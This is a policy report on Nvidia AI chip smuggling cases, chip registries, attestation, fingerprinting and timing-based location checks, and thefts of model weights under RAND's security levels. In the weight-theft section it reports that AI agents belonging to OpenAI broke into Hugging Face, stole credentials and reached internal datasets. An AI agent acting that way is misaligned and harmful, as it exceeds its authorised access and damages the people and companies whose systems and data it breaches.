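Records that name individual chips show far less smuggling. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips that travelled through South-East Asian countries and India between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS (2026) says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips mentioned in the documents. A registry of serial numbers could fill this gap if the smuggled chips had been registered when they were new.

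### Supermicro and the replica servers

The unnamed manufacturer in the March 2026 indictment is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). The company was not charged, but it confirmed its links to the three defendants, according to the Associated Press's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). They were a co-founder who sat on the board, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the co-founder and the sales manager told executives of the South-East Asian buyer to place the orders.

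The contractor has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder denies the charges, and the sales manager has not appeared in court. The plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what the other two men knew or how many servers reached China.

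That number is uncertain even in the prosecutors' account. They explicitly allege that $510 million of servers went to China in spring 2025, but also that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there. Epoch therefore assumes a total between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion.

Supermicro says that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the government. In August 2026 it said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Nvidia says that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective".

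The servers' records included purchase orders, a named end user and serial numbers. According to the indictment, the contractor helped stage the replicas for the Commerce Department in December 2025 and lied to the department's officer about servers that had already gone to China. If the allegations are true, transferring serial numbers to worthless machines was enough to pass an inspection.

The manufacturer's own checks had a further weakness, because two of the people accused of organising the scheme worked for the company. The buyer had also become one of Supermicro's largest customers, bringing in $99.7 million in a single quarter, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*. Revenue on that scale gives even honest managers some reason not to look too closely at a customer.

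A registry that listed only serial numbers, owners and addresses would probably have failed too. The buyer would have registered the servers at its warehouse, and an inspector who compared the stickers with the list would have found that they matched.

A registry that also recorded how much computing equipment each site could run might have worked better. Prosecutors say the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was ordering. At about a megawatt per 1,000 chips, 80,000 chips would need at least 80 megawatts, and a company without a site that large would have had to explain where the chips were running. Dummy servers use no electricity, so power bills would have been harder to fake than the stickers. The buyer could still have claimed that the servers were awaiting installation, but this would have become less believable with each new order.

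BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before prosecutors announced the charges, according to Epoch. A registry might have prompted an earlier hold, which could have kept many chips from being diverted, since the scheme allegedly grew over time.

### Megaspeed and 50,000 unaccounted chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, runs Nvidia chips in rented data centres. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips on visits to Megaspeed's sites. A chip registry should reveal this kind of mismatch.

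Some of the missing 50,000 could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited. Epoch considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of them went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had made several inspections and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*.

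The ministry disputes that account. It says it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, and that any visits were part of its regular monitoring of data centres, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Both statements can be true, because an inspector who sees thousands of chips running in a data centre will find nothing suspicious unless he knows how many there should be.

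An inspector with a full list of serial numbers could have detected a large shortfall by checking only a few chips. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were missing and the inspector asked to see 20 chosen at random, the chance that all 20 were in place would be about one in 10,000. Megaspeed could still have explained some absences, but it would have had to do so chip by chip.

Malaysia did not have such a list. Companies need a permit to re-export advanced US chips but not to import them, so in November 2026 the ministry was still working with customs to find out whether any of Megaspeed's chips had left the country. The United States had asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Twenty months later, Malaysia's trade minister was asking Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its checks on them, according to The Rakyat Post's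 *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

The Megaspeed case also shows why suppliers need to share warnings. The US investigation began in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. But other companies, such as Taiwan's Gigabyte, also sell servers that contain Nvidia chips. Megaspeed reportedly kept buying Nvidia chips until February 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. If that date is right, Nvidia's decision did not stop every supplier from selling to Megaspeed. A registry that all sellers had to consult could have given them all the same warning at once.

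The US government added Megaspeed to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Suppliers must get a licence before selling to companies on the list. A registry would not necessarily have shortened the delay, because officials already had strong suspicions and could have acted on them. The listing's reach is disputed. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, noticed that the listing omits the usual extension to foreign-made goods, which would matter because most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. BIS says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

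Megaspeed said on 12 November that it had hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips. If the firm publishes serial numbers and locations, outsiders could test the 50,000 figure, but a total without serial numbers would be much less convincing.

### A rack in Shanghai

In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) was in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese financing documents. Gigabyte, which built the rack, checked them and said within three days that it had shipped the system to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

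Gigabyte says it had the necessary export permits and a written promise from the customer not to divert the equipment. It does not know how the rack got to Shanghai and has asked the customer to explain. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* points out that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack.

Gigabyte's records were good enough to trace the rack quickly but did not prevent its diversion, because for about a year nobody asked where it was. During that year Gigabyte made further small deliveries to the same customer. If a registry had required the customer to prove every month that it still had the rack, Gigabyte could have stopped selling to that customer much sooner.

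The serial numbers came from financing documents. A company that offers servers as security for a loan has a reason to identify them accurately, because it wants the lender to believe that they exist, but it may want to mislead an exporter about where they are. Other lending records may therefore help investigators. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* reports that a credit registry at China's central bank lists up to 764 AI servers and modules, worth $270 million, that companies linked to the same former executive used to raise money. The filings don't show whether these servers contained banned chips or how they entered the country.

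### Smaller shipments through resellers

Smaller smugglers tend to use shell companies and false labels. Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually import chips lawfully into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China, after which the shell company disappears.

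The American company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. They had falsified shipping records, and more than $50 million in funding came from China, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. In a separate case, prosecutors charged four people with using a front company, Janford Realtor, to send hundreds of chips to China. Nvidia responded that it tracks all transactions in its chips, including second-hand sales, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. If so, it either missed these sales or did not act on them in time.

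CNAS proposes that companies notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes owner abroad. This would help most in cases like these, because a buyer of AI processors with a name like Janford Realtor ought to attract attention. But the rule would work only if sellers reported their sales, and it would not have covered the first purchase by either Hao Global or Janford Realtor, since both allegedly began their schemes inside the United States.

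In the $300 million case mentioned earlier, prosecutors charged the owner of the California firm Earthmade Computer in October 2026. One shipment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, allegedly went through Kuala Lumpur to a buyer in China. In Singapore, prosecutors have charged a company director over 917 servers that two firms bought from a local supplier in 41 transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so prosecutors in the wider case there rely on fraud law, alleging that firms lied to suppliers such as Dell and Supermicro about who would use the servers.

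Malaysian customs officers seized another 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 15 October 2026. The shipper had declared them as electric components, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. The servers were only passing through Malaysia, so a register of the chips in Malaysian data centres would not have included them. Customs officers could have looked up the servers' serial numbers in an international register, but only after opening the boxes.

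These cases partly support the economic prediction that large diverters will have real businesses and small ones will use false documents. Megaspeed, if it diverted chips at all, also had tens of thousands of chips running in real data centres. Janford Realtor appears to have been only a front. But the buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly diverted more than anyone else without having enough data centre space, so a smuggler with help inside the manufacturer may not need a convincing business.

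### Theft or diversion

Diversion rather than theft accounts for nearly all the money in the known cases. The Singapore charges are for fraud, but the firms allegedly paid for the servers and lied only about their destination, so that case is also diversion.

| Case | Amount | Type | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion sold to the buyer; $510 million expressly alleged to have reached China | Diversion | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one has not appeared |
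| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Suspected diversion | Under investigation; company denies wrongdoing |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | Diversion | Owner charged |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Diversion | Guilty pleas |
| Singapore server purchases | 917 servers in the latest charges | Diversion | Five people and six companies charged |
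| Gigabyte rack | 72 chips | Suspected diversion | Gigabyte is questioning its customer |
| California burglaries | Up to $22 million | Theft | Six men charged |
| Oakland truck | $11.4 million | Theft | Reported to police |

The two theft cases total about $33 million, or just over 1% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Theft's real share could be higher, because Epoch and CNAS were estimating smuggling to China and would not have counted stolen chips that stayed in the United States, and because victims may not disclose thefts. Still, thieves would have to steal dozens of times as much as in these two cases to match one large diversion. A registry meant to keep chips out of China should therefore focus on buyers and resellers, even though burglary is easier to detect.

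### What happened when the rules tightened

The H20 episode shows how an export rule can increase smuggling. Nvidia designed the H20 as a slower chip that it could lawfully sell in China, and by April 2025 it had sold almost $18 billion worth there. The US government then required a licence for the H20, which stopped most sales until the government relented in July. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China during those three months. One reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth.

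After the H20 ban, the chip most sought after by Chinese companies was the B200 rather than the H20, according to the Financial Times. The B200 had always been illegal to export to China. This would make sense if the ban pushed buyers who had been content with a slower, legal chip into the illegal market, where they might as well buy the best one.

Smuggling replaced only part of the lost trade by value. Nvidia had sold H20s in China for at most 16 months, so its sales there averaged at least $3.4 billion every three months, compared with $1 billion of smuggled chips. But the two were about equal in computing power, because the B200 is much faster than the H20. By Epoch's conversions, the smuggled chips came to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, and three months of H20 sales came to about 41,000. Some of the smuggling would have happened without the ban, so the ban probably reduced China's supply,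 but by much less than the comparison by value implies.

It is hard to say how much of the smuggling the H20 ban caused, because there is no comparable figure for the three months before it and B200s were becoming available at about the same time. Epoch estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, while the number of chips rose by only about two-thirds. Much of the increase therefore came from smugglers switching to faster chips. China restricted H20 imports after the United States lifted its ban, and nobody knows whether the illegal market recovered.

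Epoch reports that restricted chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the earlier example of a smuggler who buys for 100 and sells for 175 is realistic. Markups vary by deal, from $180 million of chips that sold for $230 million to $50 million of chips that sold for $103 million.

At these prices, even fairly frequent detection may not deter smugglers. If officials expose a quarter of shipments, but only after the smuggler has sold the chips for a profit of 75, he still profits on average unless the fine is above 300, three times what he paid. Epoch's 25% also includes cases that only journalists have exposed, which bring no fine. The American budget for catching smugglers is small too. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

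Chinese law does not forbid the resale of chips that the United States has restricted, so buyers in China face little legal risk and dealers can advertise the chips openly. Nvidia does not support these chips, which may lower their price somewhat, but they evidently still sell at a mark-up. A registry could therefore do little once the chips had reached China.

The November 2026 licence requirement for five countries may push smugglers towards new routes. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. That should make chips harder to obtain there, but smugglers can also buy them in the United States. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had bought advanced chips, then leased or sold them to firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips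 Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The report does not show that these chips reached China. But a register that starts recording chips at export would miss the first sale, when the buyer is easiest to identify.

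## Technical tests of checking a chip record against the chip

In several of these cases, the accused had allegedly found a way to make an existing record of the chips look accurate. Inspectors can check a record against the hardware in many ways, from adding up delivery notes to timing a chip's replies over the internet. The methods hardest to cheat need either a lot of staff or help from the chip's manufacturer.

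### Adding up the stock

The simplest check is to count the chips and compare the total with the record. Suppose a data centre company has received 12,000 chips since it opened. It has sold 1,500 to other companies and scrapped 300, so it should have 10,200. If inspectors count 9,900, 300 are unaccounted for.

Nuclear inspectors use the same calculation. A plant that handles uranium or plutonium adds what it received to its opening stock, subtracts what it shipped, and compares the result with what it has. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks these accounts and investigates the differences. Nuclear accounts nearly always have some difference, because scales are imprecise and material sticks inside pipes. Chips are counted in whole units, so a chip account should balance exactly once the company allows for chips in transit or away for repair.

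A dishonest company could still make the account balance, for example by claiming to have scrapped 600 chips to hide the missing 300, so a regulator might ask to see the scrapped chips. The regulator could also check the 12,000 against the manufacturer's sales records and the 1,500 against the buyers' records, which the company can't easily alter unless its buyers are helping it. But someone has to inspect the 9,900 in person.

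*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this kind of inspection possible immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none left. They would need permission to enter the building, which a foreign government might refuse.

### How many chips to check

Counting every chip takes a long time, so inspectors would often check a random sample. If 1% of the chips listed in the record are missing, or 100 at a site with 10,000, then checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

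The number of random checks needed to detect missing chips depends mostly on the share that are missing. If 500 of 10,000 registered chips are missing, about 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 10 are missing, it takes about 2,600 checks.

This calculation is too optimistic if the inspector checks whole servers, because a server often holds eight chips and smugglers tend to divert whole servers. The 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers. Looking for 38 servers covers 304 chips, but if the missing chips came from 12 or 13 servers, the chance of finding a gap is only about 32%. The inspector would have to look for about 270 servers to reach 95%.

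Sampling also cannot detect missing chips if inspectors read only labels and the chips have been replaced by labelled dummies, as in the Supermicro allegations. An inspector who reads 300 labels but switches on only 30 of the chips has about a 26% chance of finding a dummy, because only those 30 have really been checked.

### Who would do the checking

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had only 11 export control officers checking end users overseas, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. If properly testing one server takes ten minutes, testing 270 takes 45 hours. At that rate, one officer might test 40 large sites a year, and all 11 about 440. That could be enough for the biggest data centres, but the officers also have to check buyers of every other kind of controlled good.

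BIS had a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) argues that even that amount wouldn't fully close the gap, and suggests that BIS accredit independent auditors, though no such accreditation exists yet.

Nvidia already requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person inspections. But GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and Supermicro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have a reason to keep the customer happy. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Independent auditors might have a similar conflict of interest if the exporter chose and paid them, so it would be safer for BIS to assign them.

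Video inspections would save on travel. An auditor could direct someone with a camera around the building and ask to see particular machines. Avellar considers this easier to fake than a visit, since the company could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

### Asking the chip to identify itself

Attestation is a way for a chip to prove its identity to a remote computer. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret number, called a private key, inside the chip. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its private key. The verifier then checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to forge signatures. Because the random number is different each time, a recording of an old reply is useless.

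Checking for a cryptographic signature would be a much better test than checking a sticker, because a dummy server has no key and moving a label doesn't move the key. If the inspectors in the Supermicro case had tested a random sample of the alleged replicas this way, none could have produced a signature.

The private key is the weak point, since anyone who extracts it can sign in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its security features to resist advanced attacks by people who physically hold the chip. Such attackers might be able to read out the key with ion beams or laser microscopes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also treats protecting the key as the main security problem.

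If every chip has its own key, a smuggler who wants to hide 1,000 chips has to extract 1,000 keys. That would probably deter a small reseller more than an intelligence service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that regulators should aim for hardware on which tampering leaves evidence, as IAEA inspectors do, and don't need hardware that nobody can break into. An inspector could then open a sample of servers and look for signs of an attack on the key.

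### Fingerprints in the hardware

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical irregularities instead of a stored key. An H200, a successor to the H100, contains many small processors that work in parallel. Their program makes these processors race to add one to a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. Tiny manufacturing differences make the order vary from chip to chip.

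A single recorded pattern would not be secure, because a smuggler could save it and send it again after moving the chip. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, which changes the delays and the threads that take part in the race, so each seed produces a different pattern on the same chip. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its patterns for many seeds. A verifier would later ask the chip to run the program with a recorded seed that no earlier check had used.

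They tested the program on 24 rented H200s, with ten runs for each of two seeds on every chip. Eight of the ten runs served as the register and the other two as later checks. A single check matched the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two checks raised this to 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%).

*CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting ordinary computer processors, explains that a good fingerprint must be unique to one device and stable over time. The H200 test is a promising start on uniqueness, but it covered only 24 chips, and millions are in use. At a site with 10,000 chips, a 1.2% error rate would mean 120 mismatches in each round of single checks. Paired checks made no errors in the test, but that result is statistically compatible with up to 150 mismatches. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the patterns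 survive transport, ageing or large changes in temperature.

Recording the patterns also takes time, at about 2.9 seconds per run. To check a chip weekly for five years, a registry would need 260 seeds, and with eight runs per seed, the recording would take about an hour and 40 minutes per chip. The registry would have to keep the stored patterns secret too, because anyone who copied them could pass its checks without having the chip. A break-in could therefore be much more harmful than a leak of addresses.

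### Timing the reply

A signature shows which chip replied but not where it is. A verifier can limit how far away the chip could be by measuring how long the reply takes. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server sends a question and gets a signed reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal travelled for at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away. It may be much closer, because indirect cable routes, network equipment and the signing itself all lengthen the delay.

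A smuggler could delay a chip's replies to make it seem farther away than it is. But no signal travels faster than light, so he couldn't make a chip in Shanghai seem to be in Malaysia unless he had put its key in a decoy there. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond through air, which is faster than through fibre, and a well-funded smuggler might build a radio link to place the chip farther away than fibre would allow. A cautious verifier would therefore use the higher speed, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km.

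Timing a chip's reply to a server locates the chip accurately enough in some places but not in others. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply that reaches a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds rules out China, even under a cautious assumption about signal speed. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server there would need a reply in about a millisecond, which leaves very little time for network equipment or for signing.

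Ordinary networks are often slow. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* timed replies from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, measured from British Columbia in September 2024, and found Amazon's several times faster than Microsoft's. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km by fibre, even if it is next door. But congestion varies, so a verifier can send many requests and use the fastest reply. If one reply in 20 meets no congestion, the chance of getting at least one such reply from 100 requests is over 99%.

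Delays of this kind cause false alarms but don't let a chip that has moved too far pass the check. However, if the verifier subtracts the chip's expected calculation time, a smuggler could hide a move by speeding up the calculation. A fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds, which is nearly all of the response time, so running the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Fingerprints may therefore be better for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than for locating it remotely, unless somebody invents a much faster one.

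### Trials and costs

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found timing to be the most promising way to locate chips. GPS is more precise, but its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Precision may not matter much for export controls. CNAS (2025) proposed only that owners be able to prove a chip is not in China.

Researchers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s, according to Transformer. They used rented Google servers as landmarks, the computers at known locations that send the questions. The demonstration shows that existing chips can take part in these checks, but it doesn't show how well the method would work against someone trying to cheat it.

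Nvidia's own version was at first optional. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as software that customers could install, starting with Blackwell chips, while Nvidia explored ways to support two older generations. The software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder reports that it is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Those services can usually identify a country but are less reliable near a border.

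CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* describes software that Nvidia now requires at foreign neoclouds. The software collects a chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the data with the chip's built-in credentials and sends them to Nvidia. Nvidia and BIS can then check them against the data centre named on the export licence. This comes close to checking a registry automatically, but Nvidia runs the system and it covers only neoclouds.

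The costs look small relative to the price of the chips. Transformer cites research suggesting that Nvidia could roll out the necessary firmware update for less than $1 million. IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Spread over a million chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. The chips in the Supermicro case cost about $30,000 each, according to Epoch.

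In 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timing with inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and timing currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security.

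The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. The result is unlikely to depend on one favorable assumption, but it still compares two models, and nobody has yet counted the diverted chips that either method caught in practice. Feldgoise says that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra costs would deter. CSET recommends timing for routine use, with a small number of physical inspections.

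### When a chip doesn't reply

A timing check works only if the chip has power and a network connection. A chip in a crate or warehouse can't reply, so, as Avellar notes, the method reveals little about shipping and storage. Many smugglers divert chips at these stages. Some older chips may never support the check, and secure data centres may keep their machines off the internet.

American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers work even when the server is switched off. Smugglers now know about them and can search each shipment, but searching thousands of servers takes time and may miss some trackers.

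A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, in storage, disconnected or in China, and it is hard to tell which. Suppose 2% of a site's 10,000 chips are offline on an average day. The regulator would normally see about 200 unresponsive chips, and if someone diverted 100, the number would rise to almost 300. A week with unusually many repairs could cause the same rise.

A record of individual chips makes it easier to tell broken chips from diverted ones. Broken chips mostly return to service or are scrapped, whereas a diverted chip remains unresponsive. A regulator could require the owner to reconnect any chip that had been unresponsive for 30 days or show it to an inspector. The buyer in the Supermicro case could have claimed for a month that its servers were awaiting installation, but the replicas would never have come online.

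Someone still has to investigate chips that don't reply. If one chip in a thousand failed to reply for more than 30 days, a million chips would produce 1,000 cases, or about 125 if whole servers stopped replying together. Avellar suggests using timing to find suspicious cases and then sending an inspector or asking for a video. That would be a sensible use of 11 officers, who would no longer have to look for missing chips at sites where every chip replied.

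### A chip in the right place with the wrong user

Even a perfect location check would not detect a forbidden customer who rents chips lawfully installed in another country. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for a company with ties to China.

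ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rental supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power, which is too much to treat as a minor exception. Location software can't replace the customer checks that the November 2026 rule depends on.

A data centre could also measure what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the data centres were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested whether users could disguise their work. Even a correct result would not identify the customer.

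In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue published a test that tries to identify the type of chip used to make a model from the finished model's weights. Software usually fills a new model with pseudorandom numbers before training begins, and how it spreads them across the model depends on the chip. Some of these numbers survive training. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that Depue exactly reproduced 445 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's initial weights on a Blackwell B300, while an H100 gave a different result.

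Depue found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. His test also gave the correct chip for all 24 models he tried whose developers had already named their chips, according to those developers. That result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%, but an exact match of 445 rows is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The test is therefore good evidence that these companies had access to Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to import into China. It doesn't show which individual chips they used or where those chips were. The companies could have rented them lawfully in Malaysia, and a developer could generate the initial numbers on one kind of chip and do most of the training on another. A registry could use such a result as a reason to investigate but could not trace it to a particular chip's entry.

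### The dispute over vulnerabilities and foreign control

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could give the United States a backdoor into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely) and has argued that adding them would be a bad idea. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another industry group, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements burdensome and asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before legislating.

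Another, commercial objection is that foreign buyers might turn to suppliers whose chips don't come with American oversight, a possibility raised in the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Transformer names Huawei as a possible beneficiary, although Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale.

Supporters reply that timing needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The chip signs a random number with a key it already has, and the verifier measures the delay, so nobody has to read the customer's data. The delay also gives only a rough location. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, adds that the bill expressly does not require any mechanism that would hinder a chip's functioning. Security specialists cited by TRT World agree that engineers can build location checks without weakening the chip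 or exposing confidential information.

This is a good answer to the claim that location checks must involve a backdoor, but a less convincing defence of every product that includes them. Nvidia's software also collects power use, temperature and configuration data, which could show a competitor or a foreign government how busy a data centre is. Any program installed on thousands of servers can contain a bug that hackers exploit. A minimal program that sends only a signature would reduce both risks, and outside engineers could inspect its code.

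The worry about foreign control is harder to address with engineering, because it concerns what the US government might require later, such as Foster's licence check at start-up. A buyer in Malaysia might reasonably accept a location check today and still fear that a future update would let the United States shut down the buyer's data centre. Congress could ease that fear by banning remote shutdown, but it would then have to give up Foster's plan.

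## Thefts of model weights and tests for recognising a copy

A thief can copy a model's weights from a data centre where every chip is in its registered place and passes every check. A registry meant to protect weights therefore needs other evidence, such as a list of authorised copies and a way to recognise a stolen one.

### The known leaks

Few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known, as Reuters noted around 1 October 2026, when Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the leading AI laboratories. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

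Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

Both leaks seem to have started with someone who had lawful access, so they were closer to diversion than to a break-in. Meta presumably knew whom it had approved, but when many people hold identical copies, a list of their names can't show who posted one.

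Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a comparable theft since. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The agents belonged to OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They stole passwords and other credentials over a weekend and reached internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, but it was still checking whether they had taken customers' data. The company detected the attack by analysing its server logs.

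### Why so few cases are public

LLaMA's leak became public because somebody posted the weights, but a spy would keep stolen weights secret. RAND says that most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

If each theft of weights by a state had a 10% chance of becoming public within a few years, the chance that five such thefts all stayed secret for that long would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Someone who initially thought that five thefts and no thefts were equally likely should therefore lower the probability of five only slightly after hearing of none, from 50% to about 37%.

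Thieves who want to sell or publish a model have to reveal that they have it, so the lack of known cases is better evidence about them than about thieves who keep a model secret. There probably haven't been many successful thefts for sale or publication.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each could probably stop.

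| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical; a log of who has access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Storage only on servers; monitoring of copies across the company's network |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Central storage; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
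| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced network isolation, along with some measures that are not yet feasible |

The hardware limit at level 4 is a physical measure that can greatly slow the copying of a model without any registry. If the hardware cuts a connection from one gigabit per second to one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 93 days instead of 2.2 hours, which gives the company far longer to notice.

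Attackers differ greatly in capability. For example, RAND (2024) says in its announcement of the report that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level three or just below. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the report cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at level three, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

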